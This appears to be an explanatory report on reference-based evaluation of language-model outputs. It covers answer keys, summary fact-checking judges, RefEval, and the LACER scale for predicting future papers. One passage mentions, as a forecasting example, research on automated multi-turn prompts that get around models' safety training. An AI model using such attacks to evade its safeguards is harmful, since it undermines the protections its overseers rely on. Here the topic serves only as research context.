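Retrieved facts are a safer basis for overruling a reference than the judge's memory. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that people considered true but that reference-based labels marked wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges with only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges with retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

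### Finding the cause of a low score

If a judge follows the key faithfully, wrong keys put a ceiling on the score. Let θ be a system's true accuracy, assumed to be the same on all questions, and let m be how often it happens to give the key's wrong answer when the key is wrong. Its score is then

score = (1 − e)θ + e·m

With θ = 0.80, e = 0.10 and m = 0.05, the score is 72.5%. Even a perfect system would score only 90%, because it would never give the key's wrong answers. A score above 90% would be a warning sign, since a system can reach it only by reproducing some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because the key was in its training data.

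Models scored higher on HLE after Zhai and colleagues corrected it. On the items whose question or answer they changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. On the full exam it rose from 33.4% to 43.3%, and the other six models with published scores gained between 8 and 12 percentage points. The corrected scores may overstate the models' accuracy somewhat, because the experts used model answers as supporting evidence and reworded some questions.

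All seven models kept the same order on the full exam, so the faulty questions had lowered every score without changing the ranking. But *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database questions in which correcting the questions and reference queries could change which method ranked higher.

To find out why a particular score is low, an evaluator has to read some of the rejected answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, reference-based judging of 624 answers wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. Answers that match the reference therefore need less checking. The evaluator can assign each rejected answer to one of these causes:

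| At fault | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Candidate | An independent source supports the key |
| Key | An independent source supports the candidate |
| Judge | A person with the same reference would accept the answer |

*AutoVerifier* (2026) sorts disagreements in a similar way and adds categories for vague references and for questions with several valid answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* gives an example of a question with several valid answers. The question is about metal fatigue, and its reference answer assumes a maximum of 10⁷ load cycles, although 10⁶ is equally standard. A model that uses 10⁶ gets no credit, even though neither the model nor the judge has made a mistake.

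Suppose a system scores 60%, and an evaluator checks a random sample of 50 rejected answers. The evaluator finds that 35 were rejected because the system was wrong, 10 because the reference answer was wrong and 5 because the judge made a mistake. In those proportions, the system lost 28 of its 40 missing points to its own errors, 8 to wrong reference answers and 4 to judge errors. If all the accepted answers are correct, the system's true accuracy is about 72%, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way because the sample is small.

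## News summaries judged against a single reference summary

Even a correct reference can mislead a judge if it is only one of many acceptable answers. Lee and colleagues gave their judges deliberately false references. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, of the company Hosho, instead used human-written summaries of real news articles in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026). They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, look for errors in machine-written summaries. The judge saw each summary alone, with the article, with a human reference summary, or with both.

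The summaries came from FRANK, a collection introduced in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021). Three annotators had marked the factual errors in 2,250 machine-written summaries of 500 news articles. Kumar and colleagues used 310 of these summaries, with 320 erroneous sentences and 312 correct ones, and measured the judge's performance by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of erroneous sentences flagged + share of correct sentences left alone) / 2

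As in the swapped-reference experiment, a judge that gives every sentence the same verdict scores 0.5, which is chance level. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged sentences that contain an error.

| Shown with the summary | Erroneous sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
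| Reference | about 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Given only the summary, the judge flagged most sentences, right or wrong. Adding the article removed most of the false positives, which raised precision by 0.195. Adding the reference without the article was no better than providing the summary alone. Adding the reference to the article brought most of the false positives back and lowered precision by 0.160, or 82% of the gain from the article.

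The judge found more errors with the article and the reference than with the article alone, but apparently only because it flagged more sentences. Adding the reference led it to flag a net 56% of the erroneous sentences it had previously left alone and 56% of the correct ones, the same result as flagging the remaining sentences at random.

### Accurate sentences missing from the reference

A summary leaves out most of an article, and two good summaries can leave out different things. Suppose an article reports that a council voted on Tuesday to close the town library in June, that this will save £200,000 a year, and that 3,000 people signed a petition against it. Here are two accurate summaries:

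- "The town library will close in June, saving the council £200,000 a year."
- "The council voted on Tuesday to close the library. A petition against the closure had 3,000 signatures."

If the first summary is the reference and the second is the candidate, a judge that treats unsupported statements as errors will wrongly flag the petition. If the candidate gave the false figure of 30,000 signatures, the judge would also flag it, but would be right only by luck. The reference doesn't mention a petition, so the judge needs the article to tell the true number from the false one.

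Kumar and colleagues give this explanation for the judge's failure when it had only the reference. Its many false accusations when it also had the article are harder to explain. They suggest that the judge still relied mainly on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article for the right passage. The false accusations fit this idea, since the rate with both texts (70%) was much closer to the rate with the reference alone (85%) than to the rate with the article alone (31%). But the researchers present this as an interpretation, and they did not directly measure which text the judge used.

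The prompt may also have contributed to the result. Only the supplied material changed between conditions, so the judge may have had no instruction that an accurate summary can include facts missing from the reference. Adding that instruction would be an easy way to test whether the prompt mattered.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the experiment

The researchers repeated the two reference conditions twice and got similar results. Balanced accuracy was between 0.551 and 0.555 with the reference alone and between 0.618 and 0.627 with both texts. But all the runs used the same judge and the same collection of summaries, and other judges might handle two texts better.

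The way the researchers combined the judge's answers probably inflated the share of correct sentences it flagged. They ran the judge three times on each summary and counted a sentence as flagged if any run flagged it. If the runs were independent, a judge that flagged 33% of correct sentences in a single run would flag 70% over three runs, and one that flagged 12% would flag about 31%. The reference would still do harm in single runs, but the gap in correct sentences flagged would be about 21 points instead of 39.

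The references also weren't all faithful to their articles. Half of FRANK's articles come from XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. *PrefixNLI* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which more than 70% of XSum's reference summaries contained factual inconsistencies. Some of the inconsistent content may be true but missing from the article, and *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) presumed that the human summaries were factual. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) found a similar problem in XL-Sum, another news collection, and noted that journalists write such summaries to attract readers. Unsupported facts in the references are unlikely to be the main cause of the result, because they should mainly lead a judge to accept unsupported claims, and the judge in this experiment accepted fewer such claims.

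Kumar and colleagues also wrote down 83 testable predictions and tested 81. Of these, 32 met the numerical threshold they had set, and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions from their theory, which treats a judge as a control system like a thermostat, were wrong.

Both predictions about the reference summaries were correct, but neither was a very demanding test. The researchers wrote the first after seeing the results for the summary alone and for the article. The second would have failed only if adding the reference to the article raised balanced accuracy by more than 0.03. The researchers recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't check when each was written.

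### Questions with one correct answer

The same researchers got the opposite result on questions with one correct answer. They used 500 questions from HaluEval, each with a correct answer and a false one. The judge always saw the question, and its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no other material, 0.852 with background text containing the answer, and 0.919 with the reference answer in place of the background text. Adding the reference to the background text raised the score by 0.051. The researchers ran this test after their planned experiments and repeated it twice, with nearly identical results.

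They point out that part of the advantage arises because a correct answer in this test repeats the reference, so the judge can approve it by matching the words. The judge wrongly flagged 4.4% of correct answers with the reference, against about 15% with the background text. The share of false answers it caught is a fairer comparison, and the reference was still slightly better on that measure, at 88.2% against 85.0% with the background text.

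The score of 0.645 is a less reliable baseline than it looks. When the judge was given only the answer, without the question, balanced accuracy rose to 0.790, contrary to another of the predictions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and use it as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation remains a guess.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence that references help with such questions. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Just over half the responses concern mathematics, and the rest concern logical and general reasoning. It excludes proofs and open-ended questions. Twelve models judged the responses with and without the reference answer, and eleven were less accurate without it, by 5.6 to 19.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B fell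 from 95.8% to 78.9%, below the 81.1% that the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored with the reference. The exception, Llama-3.2-1B, scored about 44% either way, below the 50% expected from guessing.

A few of these questions have a milder form of the problem with summaries, because the correct answer can be written in several ways. When an answer has several numbers, their order usually doesn't matter, but judges often rejected responses that listed them in a different order from the reference. GPT-4o judged numerical answers with 94.8% accuracy overall and 87.1% accuracy when the answer had several numbers.

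### Choosing the better of two answers

The strongest evidence for using references on open-ended tasks comes from *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Eleven open-weight models read instructions from five datasets, each with two responses and a reference written by GPT-4o, and chose the better response. The researchers measured how often these choices agreed with those of human annotators. Each model judged every pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

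The study introduces two prompts. RefEval presents the reference as an example of a successful response and tells the judge to check facts against it, consider how it fulfils the instruction, and then choose the response that follows the instruction better. RefMatch tells the judge to choose the response that is more similar to the reference. The judge must first work out which parts of the reference are essential to the instruction, and must not count shared words or formatting if a response fails to follow the instruction.

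The table shows the average accuracy of the eleven judges. InstruSum is the dataset closest to the news experiment, with pairs of summaries written to follow specific instructions.

| Prompt | Reference | All five datasets | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier basic prompt | no | 72.3% | 70.2% |
| Earlier prompt with a reference | yes | 74.0% | 70.7% |
| Shi and colleagues' own prompt | no | 73.7% | 71.0% |
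| RefMatch | yes | 77.7% | 72.9% |
| RefEval | yes | 79.1% | 74.5% |

The earlier prompt with a reference gained little, so the instructions on how to use the reference seem to matter. RefEval also made two judges choose the same response more often, 81.4% of the time on average, up from 76.6% with the researchers' own prompt and no reference.

Weaker judges benefited most. Replacing the reference-free prompt with RefEval raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%. When GPT-4o judged with references it had written itself, its accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.6% overall but fell from 81.0% to 80.7% on InstruSum. A likely reason is that a stronger model's answer contains information a weak judge lacks, while GPT-4o gets very little new information from its own answer.

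Shi and colleagues argue that better references help strong judges too. They cite GPT-4o's accuracy on one difficult dataset, which rose from 86.8% to 88.4% after a person improved some of the references. This evidence is weak because the person edited references for only 23 of the 319 pairs, all chosen from those GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so its accuracy on them could hardly have fallen.

### Judges with references in training

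Shi and colleagues then used RefEval to train two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B. Each model first learned to imitate reference responses that DeepSeek-V3 had written to about 60,000 instructions. It then wrote five responses to each instruction and judged all ten possible pairs of its own responses, using the reference as a guide. The best and worst responses formed a training pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used these pairs to make the model more likely to produce the better response relative to the worse one.

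The next table shows the Llama model's scores on AlpacaEval, where another judge compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4.

| Training | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the references only | 53.9 |
| Then DPO, pairs chosen by ROUGE | 56.4 |
| Then DPO, pairs chosen by BERTScore | 58.8 |
| Then DPO, pairs chosen by the model without references | 67.5 |
| Then DPO, pairs chosen by the model with references (RefEval) | 73.1 |

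The imitation stage uses the same references in every row. A judge that chose pairs without using those references still did better than ROUGE or BERTScore, which measured closeness to them. How a metric uses a reference can therefore matter more than whether it has one.

### Why a reference helps in one task and harms in another

A judge that wrongly flags accurate claims can still choose the better of two answers, because it may make the same mistake on both. Suppose an accurate summary of a story about a library says that a petition has 3,000 signatures, while another summary says 30,000 and adds that the library will close in May. A judge that has only the reference, which doesn't mention the petition, flags the number of signatures in both. It still prefers the accurate summary because the May closing date contradicts the reference. If the judge were scored on finding errors in each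 sentence, flagging the correct number would count against it.

One result from Shi and colleagues fits this explanation. In a separate test, the eleven judges rated each response by itself from 1 to 5, and references raised their accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%. The researchers still measured accuracy by which of two responses got the higher rating, so a judge that rated every response one point too low would have been just as accurate. In the news experiment, ratings that harsh would have produced false accusations.

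The judge can wrongly flag more errors in one summary than in the other. If both summaries are accurate but only one happens to select the same facts as the reference, the judge may favour that one for a reason unrelated to accuracy. RefEval may make this more likely, because its instructions discourage content that goes beyond the reference.

The two studies differ in other ways too. InstruSum's instructions can specify what a summary should focus on, which leaves fewer acceptable choices of content than in an ordinary news summary. Shi and colleagues also explained to their judges how to use the reference. Testing both tasks on the FRANK summaries, with the same judge and references, would show how much the task matters.

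Until someone does this, giving the judge the article without the reference is the safer way to find errors in a summary. That advice doesn't apply to questions with one correct answer, where a response that disagrees with a sound reference is wrong.

### When several references help

More references should reduce the number of accurate statements that have no support in any of them. If each reference independently covers a given accurate statement with probability p, at least one of n references covers it with probability

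1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3, one reference covers 30% of such statements and five cover 83%. The gain would be smaller in practice because real summaries repeat the main facts and omit the same minor ones. The article supports all accurate statements, so an evaluator who has it needs no extra references for this purpose.

Extra references are most useful for word-matching scores. *References Matter* scored human summaries against one another, including in a dataset of 100 news articles with eleven summaries each. The best and worst human summaries of an article were about 35 points apart on average by ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, while the range across all the machine-written summaries was under 20. The choice of reference could therefore easily change which system ranked first. When ROUGE used only the best-matching reference for each summary, it needed five to ten references to rank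 systems as consistently as BERTScore did with one. Averaging over the references gave more stable rankings than using the best match, which also raises the scores of unrelated text, as with the many Reddit replies.

More references also brought the scores closer to human ratings on these articles, which were summarized by systems from 2017 to 2019. Adding references did not have this effect for four newer language models tested on 48 documents of various kinds. People rated those models' summaries about as highly as human ones, so similarity to a human summary may no longer have indicated quality.

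For LLM judges, the benefit of extra references depends on how they are presented. Shi and colleagues had each judge compare two responses several times, with a different reference each time, and took a majority vote. Average accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. On four of the datasets, putting three references into a single prompt gave 74.8% or 76.2%, depending on the wording, compared with 78.2% for RefEval with one reference. The prompts with three references contained much less guidance, which may explain part of the difference.

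An evaluator with one reference and a reliable source can also check the reference first and then the source. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* tested this on short factual questions with a grader called FactForm. FactForm normally accepts an answer that matches a reference, and otherwise checks it against facts retrieved from Wikipedia. The search uses only the question, so the answer can't influence it. On a scale from 0 to 1, correct answers lost an average of 0.08 points with FactForm and 0.16 to 0.20 with judges given only the references. Wrong answers received an average of 0.07 from FactForm and 0.03 from the strictest of those judges. For a news summary, the equivalent would be to accept sentences that the reference supports and check the others against the article, so that a fact isn't counted as an error just because the reference omits it.

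## Predicting the content of future papers: how to read a low score

When a model's prediction differs from the paper that researchers later write, the prediction may be poor, or it may describe good work that nobody has done yet. A similarity score can be equally low in both cases. These predictions are harder to check than news summaries, where a judge that has the article can check whether an unexpected sentence is true.

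Ajith and colleagues set this task in February 2026 in PreScience, a benchmark of 98,000 papers on AI. For each target paper, a classifier selects the key references, the earlier papers that influenced the target most. On average, a target cites 45 papers and the classifier selects about three of them. A language model receives the titles and abstracts of these three or so papers and writes the title and abstract of a new paper that builds on them. The researchers then compare this text with the target's real title and abstract.

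GPT-5, released in August 2025, did best, with an average score of 5.64 out of 10 from an LLM judge. Its BERTScore precision was 0.14. To interpret either number, we need to know what a bad prediction and a perfect one would score.

### How LACER builds its scale

The judge's scale is called LACER. Ajith and colleagues developed it because BERTScore and other existing metrics gave similar scores to very different abstracts. LACER shows the judge examples of each score, which the researchers produce automatically:

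1. They take a real paper and have a language model paraphrase its title and abstract. The paraphrase is the example of a 10.
2. One of the paper's key references is the example of a 1. They choose the one whose word overlap with the paper is in the middle of the range.
3. A language model writes eight imaginary abstracts that lead from the reference to the paper. Each step changes one feature, such as the task, the technique or the type of contribution. These are the examples of 2 to 9.
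4. They do the same for four more papers and put all five sets into the judge's prompt.
5. The judge receives a real abstract and a generated one, and rates their similarity from 1 to 10.

One set of examples leads from PyTorch, a software library for deep learning, to a surveillance system for Indian cities that recognises people's clothing and accessories. The example scored 2 extends PyTorch to live video. The example scored 4 is a dataset of labelled pedestrian images, the one scored 7 is a clothing recogniser adapted to Indian streets, and the one scored 9 is a city-wide system much like the real one. A score of 4 can therefore mean that a prediction has the right subject but the wrong kind of contribution.

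The steps may differ in size, so a score halfway up the scale doesn't mean that half the content is right. Key references are supposed to define a score of 1, but a randomly chosen key reference gets 4.31 on average, so the floor has to be measured rather than taken from the scale's definition. The prompt's examples of a 1 include PyTorch and a set of mathematics problems, which are general resources, whereas many key references are probably direct predecessors of the target paper.

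### Agreement with expert rankings

Five experts, all of whom co-wrote the study, ranked machine-written abstracts by how close their ideas came to those in the real abstract. Each of the ten target papers had ten candidates. The 250 reported rankings correspond to 25 ranked lists of ten.

To compare the metrics with the experts, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of candidates. If two rankings put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

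τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Ten candidates form 45 pairs. If two rankings agree on 36 pairs and disagree on 9, tau is (36 − 9)/45 = 0.60. A tau of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means reversed order. The study used tau-b, a version that allows for ties. The last column of the table converts tau into the share of pairs in the same order, (1 + τ)/2, ignoring ties.

| Compared with an expert's ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
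|---|---|---|
| LACER | 0.57 | about 79% |
| Another expert | 0.53 | about 77% |
| BERTScore | 0.40 | 70% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | about 64% |

A footnote in the paper gives 0.53 as the agreement between people, so 0.57 is LACER's score. But the main text says LACER only approaches human agreement, which would fit better if the two numbers were swapped. With ten target papers, a difference of 0.04 is too small to matter either way.

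A metric can agree with people more than they agree with each other. Suppose two people's ratings each have an ordinary correlation of 0.73 with the true similarity, and their errors are independent. Their ratings then correlate at 0.73² = 0.53 with each other, but a perfect metric would correlate at 0.73 with each of them. Matching human agreement is therefore a good result for LACER, but the metric may still have room to improve.

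### Two floors and a ceiling

Ajith and colleagues also scored three texts that no model had written as a prediction. The table compares their scores with those of seven of the models. The BERTScore values are evidently rescaled, since raw scores would be above 0.8 even for unrelated text.

| Text compared with the real abstract | LACER | BERTScore precision | BERTScore recall |
|---|---|---|---|
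| Random paper in the same category | 1.27 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| One of the supplied references | 4.31 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | 3.49 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 4.71 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.08 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.37 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| o3 | 5.49 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 5.64 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

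The random paper and the supplied reference are both reasonable floors, and they give very different readings of GPT-5's score:

from the random paper: (5.64 − 1.27) / (10.00 − 1.27) = 50%

from the supplied reference: (5.64 − 4.31) / (10.00 − 4.31) = 23%

The 50% measures how much closer GPT-5 came than a paper from the same broad field, such as computer vision. The 23% better reflects what the model contributed, because a program could score 4.31 by returning one of its inputs unchanged. The next table applies both floors to two models and two metrics.

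| | From the random paper | From the supplied reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, LACER | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, LACER | 39% | 7% |
| GPT-5, BERTScore precision | 0% | −10% |
| GPT-4o, BERTScore precision | 19% | 12% |

The small Llama model scores 25% of the way up from the random paper but below the supplied reference. By LACER, then, small models' abstracts are less like the real paper than a copied reference would be. Ajith and colleagues may still be right to conclude that small models can propose plausible continuations of existing work.

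### Opposite rankings

LACER and BERTScore precision rank the six OpenAI models in nearly opposite orders. Only one of the 15 pairs of models, GPT-5.2 and o3, has the same order in both rankings, so Kendall's tau is (1 − 14)/15 = −0.87.

Most of the disagreement comes from precision. GPT-5's recall is only 0.02 below GPT-4o's, but its precision is 0.11 below. Longer abstracts are a likely cause, since longer answers to Reddit questions also had lower precision.

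The study's ROUGE-L scores make it possible to estimate the lengths. Precision and recall count the same shared words but divide them by the candidate's and the reference's length, so recall divided by precision gives the candidate's length relative to the reference:

GPT-4o: 0.16 / 0.17 = 0.94

GPT-5: 0.16 / 0.11 = 1.45

The real abstracts average 187 words, so GPT-4o's would have about 175 and GPT-5's about 270. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded averages. Both models' abstracts share a sequence of about 30 words with the real abstract, but GPT-5's have more text around it.

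LACER is more believable about which model came closer in content, because it agreed better with the experts and length accounts for much of the ranking by BERTScore precision. But LACER's ranking could also depend on length, since a longer abstract has more details that might match. The experts' rankings don't settle this directly, because they compared candidates for the same paper, not the models' average performance. A simple test would be to shorten GPT-5's abstracts to about 187 words without changing the main idea, then score them again with both metrics.

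BERTScore can agree positively with the experts even though it reverses the ranking of the models. Candidates for one paper can differ greatly in content, and BERTScore detects some of those differences. Many of them cancel out when scores are averaged over thousands of papers, but a constant difference in length between the models remains.

The ceiling for BERTScore may also be too high. The instructions in the prompt were to write an abstract that another author could have written about the same findings, and a new structure was allowed. But the paraphrases had a ROUGE-L precision of 0.61, which means that about 61% of their words appeared in the real abstract in the same order. Two people who described the same finding independently would probably share fewer words. A lower ceiling would put GPT-4o more than 19% of the way from the floor to the ceiling, but GPT-5 would stay at the floor.

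### Could anyone have predicted the paper?

The paraphrase gets 10.00 because its writer had the real abstract. The score shows that LACER gives a high score to the same content in different words, but not that anyone could have predicted that content from three references. Even the prompt for the prediction task describes its example answers as "only one possible followup".

Suppose three references could lead to 20 equally good papers and researchers happen to write one of them. A forecaster who knows all 20 and picks one at random will be right 5% of the time. If the right choice scores 10 and the others average 5, the forecaster's average is

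0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.25

GPT-5's 5.64 would be an excellent result in this invented case, despite being far below the ceiling. The same score would be poor if the references pointed clearly to a single next step. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality.

The real score depends heavily on how much information the model receives. Ajith and colleagues varied the references for 984 papers, with these results for GPT-5:

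| References supplied | Average number | LACER |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection from the full list | 3 | 4.74 |
| Key references | 3 | 5.62 |
| Full list | 35 | 6.89 |

Some of the distance to the ceiling therefore reflects missing information. The full list may also make the task easier by revealing which data sets and methods the authors used, since they finish the list after doing the work.

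Memory of the published papers seems to have had little effect on the scores. GPT-5's training data ended before the first target papers appeared. For three newer models, the researchers compared scores for papers from the month before each model's training cut-off with scores for papers from the month after. GPT-5.2's score fell from 5.71 to 5.60 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 5.05 to 5.01, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 4.90 to 5.06.

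A more realistic ceiling would come from pairs of human papers that build on the same key references. Scoring one paper's abstract against the other's would show how close one research team typically comes to another's idea. If such pairs averaged 6, GPT-5 would be scoring nearly as well as human researchers.

### GPT-5 as judge of its own abstracts

GPT-5 got the highest score with GPT-5 as the judge. When Ajith and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge in a separate check, the average for GPT-5's abstracts fell from 5.66 to 4.65, while the average for supplied references fell only from 4.30 to 4.05. Paraphrases still scored 9.79.

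Measured from the supplied reference, GPT-5's position falls from 24% to

(4.65 − 4.05) / (9.79 − 4.05) = 10%

Measuring scores against a floor and a ceiling would cancel the effect of changing judges if the new judge lowered every score by the same amount or stretched the scale evenly. But when Claude replaced GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-5's abstracts lost four times as many points as the human-written references. GPT-5 may favour its own writing, or Claude may be harsher towards partial matches, long abstracts or machine-written ones.

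The order of the models was stable under the new judge, so self-preference is unlikely to explain why GPT-5 ranked first. If Claude had strongly favoured its own writing, its abstracts should have moved up the ranking. The size of GPT-5's advantage over a copied reference is much less certain. The expert rankings give only the order, so people would have to score some of the abstracts on the same 1 to 10 scale to show which judge's scores are closer to human ones.

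### How close a match has to be

You can't tell from an average LACER score how many predictions were right, because the study doesn't set a score at which a prediction counts as a match. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) defines two standards for a match. The Directional judge accepts an idea if it has the same research direction and type of contribution as the target paper and is a concrete, plausible proposal. The stricter Essence judge also requires the idea to share the paper's central object, such as its main method, and that object's defining mechanism or principle.

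The study, from October 2026, measures how much help a model needs to reach each standard. The model asks multiple-choice questions about the target paper and gives a probability to each possible answer. A second model, which has a summary of the paper, picks the answer. An answer to which the first model gave probability p counts as −log₂ p bits of help, so unexpected answers count for more. In a simplified example, the first model gives "computer vision" a probability of 0.30, so that answer counts as 1.74 bits. The three answers in the example add up to 7.38 bits, which means the first model would have picked all three unaided with a probability of 2^(−7.38), or about 1 in 170.

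One target paper described SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents. At 48.2 bits of help, the Directional judge accepted a proposal for a shared library in which a language model checks each contributed skill. The proposal lacked SkillNet's system for organising the skills and the relations between them. With that added, it passed the Essence judge at 64.1 bits, although it did not mention the name SkillNet or the paper's method of creating skills from online code.

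The next table shows the help needed to match half of the 87 target papers. GPT-5.5 was the judge throughout, and the combination consists of Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Directional | Essence |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 47.5 bits | 70.4 bits |
| GLM 5.3 | 59.9 bits | 102.4 bits |
| Combination of three models | 43.2 bits | 55.8 bits |

The stricter standard also lowers the pass rate. GLM passed the Directional judge on 80% of the papers with up to 108.3 bits of help, but it never reached 80% under the Essence judge within the study's budget. The gap between GLM and Opus 5 is 12 bits under the Directional judge and 32 under the Essence judge, so the lenient standard makes the two models look more alike. Opus 5 passed the Essence judge on 74 papers, or 85%. On those papers, the average help it needed rose from 56.8 bits under the Directional judge to 72.2 under the Essence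 judge. Each extra bit halves the guaranteed chance of producing the idea unaided, so 15.4 more bits reduce it by a factor of about 43,000.

Wen and colleagues warn that a tiny chance of producing one particular paper doesn't mean a model's other ideas are bad. A low LACER score doesn't mean that either.

A prediction is more likely to match when it is compared with many papers. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models read the recent literature on a machine-learning topic and propose five ideas. For each idea, a search retrieved the ten most similar papers from roughly the next four months. A judge gave each paper three scores from 0 to 3, for how well it matched the idea's problem, method and specific content. A match required at least 5 points for problem and method together and at least 2 for specific content.

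One proposed idea was an automated search for multi-turn prompts that get around a model's safety training. Two later papers both scored 3 for the problem and 2 for the method. For specific content, the judge gave 2 to the paper whose system chose from seven known attacks and 1 to the paper whose system invented its own. It accepted the first paper and rejected the second, so a single point on a four-point scale decided whether the forecast counted as having come true.

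With the best prompting method, at least one of GPT-4.1's five ideas matched in 76% of the tests. Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, reached 95%. This may be partly because Qwen's ideas were broader. In a sample that GPT-4.1-mini rated for breadth without seeing the later papers, the match rate rose from 20.5% for the narrowest ideas to 40.6% for the broadest. Requiring 3 points for specific content reduced the lead of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 over GPT-4.1 from 19 to 16 percentage points. The requirement doesn't remove the advantage of breadth, because a vague idea can still fit a particular paper very well.

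People also disagree about what counts as a match. Li and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.135 among eight annotators in an earlier version of the study. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two people, corrected for chance, and 0.135 is only slightly better than chance. Changing the judge also had a large effect on scores. GPT-4.1-mini found a match in 54.5% of the tests of one specially trained system, while Qwen3.5-9B found one in 29.6%. Qwen returned no usable verdict at all in 72 of the 624 tests, which could explain at most 11.5 points of the 24.9-point gap. Partial failures in other tests may explain some of the rest.

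In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retrieve the ten most similar later papers, have a judge score each against the proposal, and keep the highest score, with no cut-off. This gives credit to an idea that differs from the target paper but resembles another one. It also raises the score that a poor proposal can get by chance, just as keeping the best of many Reddit replies does.

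A good part of a model's score may come from the research question in its input. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 63.0 out of 100 when given a research question and several earlier papers, 62.6 with the question alone, and 51.3 with only the papers. The researchers derive each question from a later paper, although they try to keep that paper's key ideas out of it.

### Diagnosing a low score

A low score has at least five possible causes, and four checks help to tell them apart.

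| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Severe judge | People score a sample on the same scale | Their scores are clearly higher |
| Length or style | Rewrite the reference in the candidate's length and style, then score it | The rewritten reference also scores low |
| Bad reference | Compare the reference with its source, such as the full paper | The reference is wrong or omits the main point |
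| Valid alternative | Experts assess the candidate without the reference | The candidate is sound |
| Wrong content | Experts assess the candidate without the reference | The candidate has a serious fault |

The rewritten reference is the easiest place to start because it needs no experts. For GPT-5, an evaluator could expand real abstracts to about 270 words in GPT-5's style, without adding new claims, and measure their BERTScore precision. If precision fell from 0.71 to 0.30, for example, a score of 0.14 would look much less bad. If it stayed near 0.71, length and style would explain little of the low score.

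Testing a judge on paraphrases isn't enough to show whether it scores harshly. As judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both gave paraphrases nearly full marks, but their scores for GPT-5's predictions differed by a whole point. The human-scored sample therefore has to include partial matches. Once the evaluator knows the judge's errors, they can correct for them, as with examination answers.

A reference can be unsuitable even if it is entirely true. In *Priced Guidance*, all five models failed even the Directional standard on only one of the 87 targets, the paper on the Kimi K3 model. Wen and colleagues attribute the failures to the paper's many new techniques, which a single idea can hardly cover. An evaluator could split such a paper into separate contributions and score the prediction against each one.

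Telling a valid alternative from wrong content takes the most work. Ajith and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort 240 low-scoring predictions by type of failure, and most addressed the wrong problem or moved to a different application. These categories describe how a prediction differs from the published paper, so a prediction in either one could still be a good idea.

Wang and colleagues had three graduate students with reviewing experience compare 60 proposals from the team's trained version of Qwen2.5-14B with proposals derived from published papers on the same questions. The model's proposal won 25 times, the other won 25 times and 10 were ties, although the model's average similarity score was only 69.7 out of 100. Experts can therefore rate a proposal as highly as one based on published work even when it matches the reference imperfectly.

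Experts can still be wrong about whether an idea will work. The researchers also had a coding agent carry out two of the model's proposals, and one, a new prompting method, raised accuracy on MATH by 4.17%. Two proposals are too few to estimate how often such ideas succeed. A larger test could randomly sample 50 low-scoring predictions, have experts mark each as sound, faulty or too vague to test, and then try some of the sound ones.
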